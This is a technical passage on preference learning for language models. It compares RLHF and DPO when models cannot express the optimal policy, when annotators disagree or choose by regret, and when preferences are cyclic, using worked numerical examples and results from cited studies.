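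The value of a prefix also depends on which policy completes the response. In the example, the expected reward after v is 1.4 if the reference policy continues and 1.644 if the optimal policy does. Gao and colleagues therefore update their reward model with fresh samples as the policy improves. For the same reason, prefix scores are harder to reuse with another policy than a score for the complete response, which stays the same whichever model wrote it.

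## When the policy class cannot express the optimal policy

RLHF and DPO are guaranteed to reach the same policy only if the network can express the Boltzmann policy π*. A real network may not be able to, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all its responses, so making one response more probable also shifts the probabilities of others. If π* lies outside the policy class, each method produces an approximation, and the two approximations can differ even with unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

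### Two ways to approximate the optimal policy

The objective value of every policy π is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Maximising the objective within any set of policies therefore means finding the member with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. RLHF with an accurate reward model does this. It also can't end with a lower expected reward than the reference policy, provided the class contains the reference policy. The reference policy has no penalty, so its objective value equals its expected reward. The best policy in the class has at least the same objective value, and its expected reward is that value plus its penalty.

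DPO minimises something else. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited data it finds the policy in the class that minimises

Σ n(y,y') d(P(y,y'), P_π(y,y')),

where the sum runs over all pairs for all prompts. Here n(y,y') is the number of times annotators compared the pair, P is the annotators' probability of preferring y to y', and P_π is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards predict. The function d is the KL divergence between two choice probabilities, d(p,q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The proof takes one step. The average DPO loss on a pair equals d plus the entropy of the annotators' choices, and that entropy doesn't depend on the policy.

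If the class contains π*, every term can be zero at once, and the counts n make no difference. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair may worsen it on another, and the counts, which do not appear in the RLHF objective, determine which pair matters more.

The difference can be slight. Suppose that in the example with responses A, B and C, the network cannot tell B from C, so it must keep their probabilities in the ratio 3 to 2 that they have under π_ref. With β = 1:

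| Method and data | A | B | C | Objective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, exact reward | 0.198 | 0.481 | 0.321 | 0.927 |
| DPO, pairs drawn from π_ref | 0.209 | 0.475 | 0.316 | 0.927 |
| DPO, only A against B | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 | 0.913 |
| DPO, only A against C | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.352 | 0.905 |

The unrestricted optimum has a value of 1.027, so the restriction lowers the value that both methods achieve by about 0.1. The choice of method and data lowers it by at most another 0.022.

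### An example in which DPO lowers the reward

Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with a much worse outcome. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy is uniform over them. The trained policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. Raising θ therefore favours response 1 at the expense of response 2, the best one.

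Suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The annotators' rewards for these differ by 1, and the policy's implicit rewards for them differ by βθ, so at β = 1 DPO ends close to θ = 1. The comparisons correctly rank response 1 above response 3, but this policy can raise 1 relative to 3 only by also suppressing response 2.

| Policy (β = 1) | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward | Objective value |
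|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all 1 against 3 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| RLHF, exact reward | −0.995 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| π*, outside the class | none | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 2.58 | 2.31 |

DPO makes the best response the least probable, and its expected reward ends up lower than the reference policy's. Even a modest change in the other direction, to θ = −0.5, would have raised the expected reward to 2.20. More annotation of the same kind would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

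Even a partial skew can move DPO in the wrong direction. When Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each other pair, DPO ended at θ = 0.40 with an expected reward of 1.90. They also tried IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, and DPOP, which adds a penalty to DPO's loss to keep the winning response probable. Both also moved in the wrong direction, but only to θ = 0.10.

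A developer could balance the comparisons, as in the third row of the table, but this does not always solve the problem, because the best mixture of pairs depends on the policy class and on the rewards that the comparisons were supposed to reveal.

### Forward and reverse KL

RLHF minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), rather than the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π). The direction matters only when the policy can't match π*. Reverse KL heavily penalises producing responses that π* almost never gives, but only lightly penalises leaving out some that it does give. Forward KL does the opposite, so *Beyond RLHF* describes reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering.

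The same one-parameter policy shows the contrast if responses 1 and 2 both have a reward of 1 and response 3 has a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, π* splits its answers evenly between the two good responses and almost never gives the third, which no policy in the class can do. RLHF produces a policy that nearly always gives the same good response and has an expected reward close to 1. The policy with the lowest forward KL has θ = 0, so it gives the bad response a third of the time and has an expected reward of 0.667.

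*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO minimises the forward KL and therefore spreads probability over responses between the peaks of π*. In this symmetrical case, DPO stays at θ = 0 if every pair appears equally often, because the pulls towards responses 1 and 2 cancel. But the claim is not true in general, because DPO with two responses at a time fits choice probabilities, not the distribution π* itself. With rewards 2, 3 and 1 and β = 1, forward KL has a single solution, θ = −0.68, while DPO can end anywhere from −2 (if all comparisons are between responses 2 and 3) to 1, depending on which pairs are compared. DPO and forward KL have the same solution at β = 1 if the annotator picks the best of a very large number of samples from π_ref, since the DPO loss then averages over responses distributed like π*.

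Ji and colleagues' own method, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), is designed to minimise the reverse KL without reinforcement learning. It samples several responses from the reference model and forms two distributions over them, one from the policy's log-ratios and one from the exponentiated rewards. Training then reduces the reverse KL between the two. They prove that with enough samples this moves the policy in the same direction as reinforcement learning, for any policy class. They report better results than DPO and PPO on summarisation, dialogue and instruction following.

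Reverse KL has its own weakness, since it can favour a policy that gives less varied answers. Dymetman considers an example with three valid responses, each with a reward of 1, and two invalid ones, each with a reward of 0. One candidate policy is valid 93 per cent of the time and almost preserves the reference model's proportions among the valid answers. Another is valid 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer 88 per cent of the time. If a class contained only these two, the second would score higher under the RLHF objective at any β below about 0.064. If the class were unrestricted, the optimal policy would approach the reference model with the invalid answers removed as β shrinks, so there would be no need to trade variety for validity. Dymetman argues that restricted classes help to explain why reinforcement learning on checkable answers often reduces variety. RLHF finds the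 policy in the class with the highest penalised reward, but a developer who wants varied answers may prefer another.

### More equivalent rewards, and AuxDPO

With an unrestricted policy class, two rewards have the same optimal policy only if they differ by a constant for each prompt. In a restricted class, rewards can differ in more ways without affecting the result, because a reward influences training only through the changes that the policy is able to make. Gopalan and colleagues work out the condition for large β. Two rewards whose difference is δ lead RLHF to the same policy if

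E[δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0,

where the average is over prompts and responses from the reference policy, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

In the example, the three gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires δ to be equal for responses 1 and 2 and allows any value for response 3. The rewards (2, 3, 1), (2, 3, 2.5) and (2, 3, −10) are equivalent in this sense. A small change in θ moves probability between responses 1 and 2 and barely changes the probability of response 3, so the reward of response 3 does not affect the first small step.

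Gopalan and colleagues' method, AuxDPO, uses this extra freedom. It adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset, allows only offsets that satisfy the condition, and minimises the usual DPO loss over the policy and the offsets together. In the example, the adjusted rewards are θ + c, −θ + c and d, where c and d are free. These can match all the annotators' reward differences at once, and matching the difference between responses 1 and 2 requires θ = −0.5, so the result no longer depends on the counts. After training, the developer discards the offsets and keeps the policy.

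The condition is only an approximation, and in the example it is poor at β = 1. RLHF reaches θ = −0.5 for the rewards (2, 3, 2.5) but −0.995 for (2, 3, 1), although the analysis treats these rewards as equivalent. AuxDPO therefore moves in the right direction but stops about halfway. The approximation is better at β = 10, where AuxDPO gives −0.050 and the exact answer is −0.053. But the choice of method also matters less there, because no method moves far from the reference policy. The expected reward is 2.02 under RLHF and 1.97 under DPO with the skewed comparisons, against 2.00 for the reference policy.

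For language models, Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model scores a good response above a bad one. They trained on either part of the benchmark or UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table shows the percentage change, relative to the base model, in how often the trained model scores the better answer higher.

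| Model | Training data | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same benchmark | 57.1 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 8.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Same benchmark | 39.6 | 45.8 | 77.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | UltraFeedback | 6.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Same benchmark | 53.1 | 61.8 | 55.1 | 65.3 |
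| Qwen3 0.6B | UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 22.2 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO did better in every row, and also when the 8B model wrote answers. After training on UltraFeedback, the model answered 39.3 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1 per cent with DPO, up from 25.4 per cent before training.

It is less clear that AuxDPO helps for the stated reason. A large network has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients for those responses are usually linearly independent. Only zero offsets then satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the exact condition with a penalty on each small batch and add a term that rewards nonzero offsets. These offsets may work as a general regulariser. The experiments also don't include a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they can't show that AuxDPO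 comes closer to the RLHF solution.

A further test fits the theory better. Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of the network they trained, from all of its blocks down to only the last block or only a LoRA adapter inside it (a few added low-rank matrices). AuxDPO's advantage was clearest when they trained only the last block or only the adapter, the settings that restrict the policy class most.

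### When the reward model is limited too

A reward model can also be too limited to express the annotators' reward, and this reverses the advantage. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse the combinations of these limits, assuming exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn from π_ref. They judge each policy by its objective value under the true reward.

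| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains π* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*, and RLHF may not |
| No | No | Either can win |

The example with rewards 1, 1 and 0 proves that the gap in the second row can be strict. Moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model gives an example for the third row. Suppose that the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must give response 3 the average of the scores of responses 1 and 2. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, and RLHF returns the reference policy unchanged. DPO finds π* because it doesn't fit a separate reward model, so the restriction doesn't affect it.

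The last row has a definite answer in one special case. RLHF and DPO tie if the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, apart from constants, as Swamy and colleagues had already proved. Shi and colleagues add that online DPO can beat both. Here online DPO means that annotators judge new pairs sampled from the policy as it changes.

The benefit of new pairs follows from a way of writing the RLHF gradient. A step that improves the penalised objective is also a step that reduces the average of

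[(r(x,y) − r(x,y')) − (r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y'))]²

over pairs drawn from the current policy, with the drawn pairs held fixed during the step. So RLHF also fits reward differences between pairs. It differs from DPO in using squared errors in the reward instead of errors in choice probabilities, and pairs from the current policy instead of a dataset. Online DPO removes the second difference.

The first remains, because the logistic function is nearly flat for pairs whose implicit rewards are far apart, so these pairs have little effect on training. The PILAF sampling scheme compensates by drawing them more often. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with PILAF approximately follows the RLHF gradient if the implicit reward differences are already close to the true ones. The approximation can break down when rewards are large or the fit is poor, and a restricted policy class causes a poor fit.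 Shi and colleagues construct a case in the second row of the table where online DPO with PILAF ends no better than ordinary DPO, and both are worse than RLHF.

Shi and colleagues then tested the table's predictions with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward and comparing RLHF with online DPO. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was limited, and also when both were, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model in the latter case.

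### A simple reward and limited data

Even when both classes contain the right answer, learning a policy may take more comparisons than learning a reward model. Nika and colleagues' bounds are worse for DPO when the policy has more dimensions than the reward. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which the dimensions are equal. Each response has two tokens with d features each, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of its features, where k is much smaller than d.

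This sparsity can be used to fit a reward model, by searching for a solution with few nonzero weights, but not to fit a policy directly, because the soft value in the policy's first-token probabilities can depend on all d features. Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in reward differences on the compared pairs. With n comparisons, and ignoring constants, this error is at most (k log d)/n for the best sparse reward model and at least d/n for DPO.

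The advantage is a factor of d/(k log d). Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which effective reward models used between 4.2 and 7.5 per cent of their features, so with 4,096 features the factor is only between 1.6 and 2.9. The reward estimator that achieves this advantage must search over all sets of k features, which is impractical for large d. A practical estimator, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, has a bound of √(k log d/n). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of the order of d², and at that size √(k log d/n) is larger than d/n. The theorems therefore don't establish an advantage for the practical method.

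Shi and colleagues' experiment agrees with the theory but can't confirm the proposed cause. They trained GPT-2-large both as a reward model and with DPO on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about quality or safety. As data became scarcer, the explicit reward model scored responses better than the DPO model did. The sparsity in the theory could explain this, but so could any other property that makes a finished response easier to score than to generate.

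### Are large language models flexible enough?

Conclusions drawn from a policy with one parameter may apply only partly to a network with billions. A large network can usually assign almost any set of implicit rewards to the responses in its dataset, so the fits on different pairs need not conflict, and the counts matter much less. Because there are more possible responses than parameters, the network can't express every reward, but annotators' rewards are not arbitrary, and a network may come close to them.

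Ji et al. and Dymetman both cite a 2021 result by Lin et al. that autoregressive models of practical size cannot express some distributions. For some rewards, no efficient network can compute the soft values that π* requires. This shows that the gap exists for some rewards, but not how large it is for the rewards behind annotators' preferences.

A short training run may also reach fewer policies than the number of parameters suggests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DPO training stopped well short of its optimum, so a trained policy may be far from the best fit that its architecture allows. Many developers also train only a small adapter, which restricts the policy class by design. The most direct evidence that capacity matters in such restricted classes comes from Gopalan and colleagues' results with adapters and Shi and colleagues' results with frozen networks. In Gopalan and colleagues'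 experiments, accuracy improved little once three quarters of the blocks were trainable, which suggests that capacity is a weaker constraint in full fine-tuning.

Shi and colleagues also list larger published experiments that agree with their table, but these don't isolate the effect of the policy class. For example, they attribute DPO's win over PPO on film reviews to a weak reward model, but DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward.

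A clean measurement would train the same large network by both methods on labels from a known reward until neither improved, then compare the objective values. None of these studies does that at scale. Shi and colleagues came closest when they trained all of GPT-2-large's parameters and gave RLHF the true reward, multiplied by 0.4, 1 or 4. RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the multiplier, although the policy class stayed the same. They attribute this to the gradient approximation breaking down at large rewards. A gap between the two methods therefore does not by itself show that the policy class was too small. The reply that large models are flexible enough remains plausible but untested for full fine-tuning, and the evidence is against it for small adapters.

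## When annotators do not choose as the model assumes

RLHF and DPO usually assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that some reward fits the choice probabilities exactly under this model if and only if each response y can be assigned a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y' are h(y)/h(y'). The reward is then log h(y).

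If no set of scores fits every pair, the loss still has a minimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a reward model then minimises the same weighted error that Gopalan and colleagues derived for DPO, in which pairs that appear more often count for more. In Gopalan and colleagues' examples, the pair counts mattered because the policy class was too small. When annotators don't choose as the model assumes, the counts matter even if the network can express any set of scores, because none of them fits every pair.

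With unrestricted networks and unlimited data, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy even when annotators don't choose as the model assumes. The link between policies and rewards doesn't depend on how annotators choose, so both methods fit the same wrong reward r̂, and the resulting policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r̂/β).

A good fit is weak evidence about how people choose, because the Bradley-Terry model can also fit data that no Bradley-Terry annotator produced. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit is exact whenever a developer draws the winning and losing responses independently from two distributions, as in noise contrastive estimation. The SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 recipes do roughly this when they pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer.

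### Lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators who judge coffee by its temperature, on a scale from −10 to 10. One likes iced coffee, with an implicit preference distribution concentrated around −2.5. The other likes hot coffee, with a wider distribution around 2.5. For each comparison, the simulation drew two temperatures at random and let the iced-coffee drinker choose with probability 0.4 and the hot-coffee drinker with probability 0.6. It did not record who had chosen. The researchers then fitted a policy as though a single annotator following the Luce rule had made all the choices. The fitted policy produced lukewarm temperatures, which neither annotator likes.

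The reason is that lukewarm coffee is everyone's second choice. The iced-coffee drinker prefers it to hot coffee, and the hot-coffee drinker prefers it to iced. Against a coffee of random temperature, the ideal iced coffee wins about 69 per cent of the pooled comparisons and the ideal hot coffee about 75 per cent, while a coffee at 0 wins about 76 per cent and one at 1.5 about 78 per cent. In the same researchers' earlier simulation, a single annotator's distribution had both peaks, and the fit recovered both.

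Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the test with sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news text. They used their short-sentence and long-sentence language models as annotators, with the length-normalised choice rule, and sampled pairs from a model trained on sentences of both lengths. In one dataset, one of the two annotators, chosen at random, judged each pair. In the other, a single annotator judged every pair, using an equal mixture of the two models as its implicit preference distribution. The policy trained on the first dataset wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's model did. The policy trained on the second wrote mostly short and long sentences, as expected from the mixture.

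They also tried to separate the annotators without knowing who had made each choice. This worked for coffee, where they set the number of groups to two, but failed for sentences.

### Borda count and average reward

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward fitted to the pooled choices of people who disagree ranks responses by their Borda counts, if every pair appears equally often. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that it wins against the alternatives.

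The proof is short. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each response's score is zero, which means that for every response y

Σ_y' σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y')) = Σ_y' P(y preferred to y').

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict, and the right side is the actual number. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

This order can differ from the order by average reward. Suppose that the rewards 0, 1 and 2 in the three-response example are averages over two groups, each of which follows the Bradley-Terry model:

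| Group | Share of annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minority | 20% | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Average reward | | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Borda count | | 0.390 | 0.605 | 0.505 |
| Fitted reward | | 0 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The pooled annotators pick B over A 73.1 per cent of the time, C over A 60.0 per cent and B over C 58.5 per cent. B therefore has the highest Borda count and the highest fitted reward, although C's average reward is twice B's. At β = 1, RLHF and DPO both produce a policy that chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.319, 0.474 and 0.207, for an average reward of 0.89. The policy for the true average rewards has probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, for an average reward of 1.35. As β falls, the fitted policy moves towards B, while the policy for the true averages moves towards C.

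The logistic function causes the disagreement. The minority already picks C over B almost every time, so raising its reward for C from 10 to 100 would barely change the comparisons, though it would add 18 to the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns not to mention the grant, which greatly harms the few users who need it.

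A better algorithm can't solve this problem with the same data. If every annotator valued C at 0.34 less than B, 58.5 per cent of choices between them would also go to B, but the average would favour B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order by average reward from anonymous comparisons. They also find that the fitted reward and the average put the responses in the same order if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response.

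The average is not obviously the right target. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward of 10 means that the minority picks C over A with odds of about 22,000 to 1. Those people might benefit enormously from C, or they might only be very consistent. Averaging rewards treats consistency as a measure of benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But under the Borda count, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in elections, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

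### Results on direct alignment with mixed groups

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO. DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by a weighted Borda count, in which each alternative counts in proportion to how often it appears in the dataset. This ranking can therefore depend on which responses the developer chose to compare.

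In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups give three responses the rewards (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). Raising the third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent, while keeping the other two equally common, makes DPO rank the first response above the second instead of below it. This could not happen with a single Bradley-Terry annotator. To see whether it matters for real opinions, they estimated the rewards of different political groups for the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared could alter the Borda order for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. These figures depend on the choice model they used to estimate the rewards. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares selecting responses to designing a ballot, which fits these results.

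They also give an example like the coffee experiment, in which one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. However, they win only 50.3 per cent of comparisons against either alternative, so the fitted rewards differ by about 0.013. The policy would hardly favour medium summaries at β = 1, and would clearly favour them only at a very small β.

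Knowing a little about who made each choice helps. Shirali and colleagues propose a corrected version of DPO that needs pairs of comparisons by the same person. If g is the average reward gap between two responses and v is its variance across people, the share who prefer the first is approximately

σ(g) + ½ σ''(g) v,

where σ'' is the second derivative of σ. DPO uses only the first term. Linked comparisons make it possible to estimate v, which anonymous ones do not. In a simulation with three groups and 40 possible responses, DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

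The approximation is accurate only when disagreement is fairly mild. In the table above, the gap between C and B has an average of 1 and a variance of 16, so the formula predicts that 0.4 per cent of choices go to C, but the actual figure is 41.5 per cent.

If someone from every group judges every pair, the average reward gap can be recovered exactly from the unanimous verdicts. Suppose there are five equally large groups, four with the majority's rewards and one with the minority's. The odds that all five pick C rather than all five picking B are the product of the groups' separate odds, e^(−1−1−1−1+9) = e^5. Among unanimous verdicts, C therefore beats B as if the reward gap were 5, the sum of the five groups' gaps. Multiplying the implicit reward difference by 5 inside the DPO loss recovers the average gap of 1.

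The method discards most of the data, because the groups in this example agree on only about one judgement in 190. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, every direct loss that reliably finds the right policy must discard the pairs on which people disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on a pair only through the policy and the reference policy. To use all the data, they suggest fitting a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, relabelling the pairs with the average, and running DPO.

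The advantage comes from fitting each group separately before combining the results, which doesn't require explicit reward models. A developer could instead train a DPO policy for each group and average the implicit rewards.

Another option is to ask annotators to compare three responses instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for this when the developer doesn't know which group an annotator belongs to. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), their analysis implies that two-way choices can mix the groups' preferences so that they can't be separated without further structure. Unlike a single choice, a ranking of three responses shows which preferences occur together in one person.

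Disagreement among annotators may not mean that they form groups with different preferences. An even split could come from two opposed camps or from indifferent people who have to pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how far comparison data can distinguish these cases.

### Choices based on regret

The usual model assumes that annotators compare fragments of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people instead judge each fragment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

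Their examples make this plausible. In one fragment, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the fragment ends before it hits. In another, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first fragment has the higher total reward because it contains no penalty, but most people would prefer the second. In a different task, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0 and the steps away have a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that an annotator picks the steps towards the goal 98 per cent of the time.

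To define regret, let V*(s) be the best expected return from state s and Q*(s,a) the best expected return after taking action a there. The difference between them is the optimal advantage,

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

An action's advantage is zero if it is the best action and negative otherwise. A fragment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages. The regret model replaces the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with these advantages.

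Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a grid world, a simple simulated map, and found that the regret model predicted them better than the usual one. Policies learned with it also tended to match people's preferences better. But the regret model assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar field. Neither model includes all the known quirks of human judgement. For example, Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people are sensitive to risk and discount the future differently from the standard models.

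### Fitting a policy to regret

If people choose by regret, the policy is the natural thing to fit. With soft values in place of V* and Q*, and no reference policy, the optimal policy satisfies

β log π*(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right side is a soft version of the advantage, so the score of a fragment is β times the sum of the log probabilities of its actions. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts this score into the usual loss and fits the policy directly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that this avoids the need to estimate the optimal value function again each time the reward changes, which is a difficulty in learning a reward from regret.

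In the token version of the three-response example, an annotator might see only the first token, u or v. The usual model predicts an even split, because neither token earns any reward by itself. But v can lead to B or C. Its log-ratio under the optimal policy is 0.496, compared with −1.027 for u, so an annotator who thinks about what could follow would pick v about 82 per cent of the time.

The two models make the same predictions for complete responses to the same prompt because the soft values cancel. The derivation of DPO therefore works under either model, and we can't tell from comparisons of complete responses which one annotators follow.

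In the earlier example with two buttons, a policy's log-ratios could not distinguish a left press that won the prize from one that didn't, so they predicted an even split. That is wrong for an annotator who judges by reward but right for one who judges by regret, because the agent made the same decision both times. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by regret or by reward, depending on their training and on how the developer asks. Their human data came from a task without chance, so it doesn't settle which is more common.

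### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

A developer who assumes the usual model and receives choices based on regret will fit the advantage and call it a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, find that this is harmless if the fit is exact. The best actions in each state then score 0 and all others score below 0, so a policy reaches the highest possible total, 0, only by taking a best action every time. The optimal policies are therefore the same as for the true reward. Reinforcement learning is then unnecessary, because picking the highest-scoring action in each state is already optimal.

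An approximate fit can be much worse. In the task where the agent loses 1 point per step, standing still has an advantage of −1. If the fitted scores are too high by 1.5 in every state, standing still scores 0.5 per step, so an agent that maximises its total score can collect points forever by waiting and never needs to reach the goal. This error can't be detected from the data if both fragments in each comparison have the same number of steps, because it cancels. Knox and colleagues show that the damage depends on the total score an agent can collect by following a loop from a state back to itself. If the scores are too low instead, the agent may prefer to end the task early, even with a bad outcome.

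Picking the highest-scoring action in each state avoids the problem, because a constant error doesn't change which action is best. Fitting a policy also avoids it, because the action probabilities in each state must add to one, so training can't add 1.5 to every β log π(a|s). This normalisation only removed an irrelevant constant when annotators compared complete responses, but here it removes an error that would have changed the agent's behaviour.

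Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot on a reward for its next reply, as if the conversation ended there, even though annotators judge replies mid-conversation. This is justified if the reward is really an advantage, because the annotator has already taken the rest of the conversation into account.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B respectively, and always choose the response they rank higher. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No single reward can match these majority preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

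If every pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, and RLHF and DPO both return the reference policy. If the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B and B with C, both methods fit it perfectly with rewards of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. They then rank A well above C, although most annotators prefer C to A.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives up the single score. The developer fits a preference model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one wins, so it can represent a cycle. The probability that policy π beats policy π' is

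P(π beats π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π'(y') P(y preferred to y').

The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Such a policy always exists if any policy is allowed. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a response and the annotators pick the winner. In practice, training also penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

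In the even cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. A less even cycle shows how this differs from a fitted reward. Suppose that annotators pick A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent, and C over A 60 per cent:

| Response | Borda count | Probability in the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.167 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.167 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.667 |

A fitted reward ranks A first because A beats B by a large margin. But a policy that always answers A loses to one that always answers C in 60 per cent of comparisons. The Nash policy wins exactly half the time against each of the three responses, and therefore against any mixture of them.

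This policy, like any other, is the Boltzmann policy for some reward. But that reward does not predict the annotators' choices, so fitting a reward model or a DPO policy to those choices would not recover it.

Nash learning doesn't solve the problem of minorities with strong preferences. In the example with the two groups, B beats both A and C, so the Nash policy always answers B, even though C has the highest average reward. Nash learning also can't distinguish cycles that reflect real disagreement from those that reflect careless annotation.

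### Where the two routes still differ

An experiment by Shirali and colleagues helps separate errors common to both routes from errors specific to one. They relabelled a dataset of chatbot conversations using three simulated groups, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length, and trained Llama-3-8B on the new labels, both as a reward model and with DPO. The table shows how often each model's scores agreed with the average reward on test pairs.

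| Training labels | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One random group per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous verdicts | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Unanimous labels improved both methods by 4.3 points, as one would expect if pooling had harmed both in the same way. The 22-point gap between the columns needs another explanation, because the two methods have the same best fit on the same labels. Perhaps a network learns to score length more easily than it learns a policy whose log-ratios depend on length. To get unanimous labels, the researchers sampled the simulated groups' choices for each pair until all three agreed, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from discarding data.

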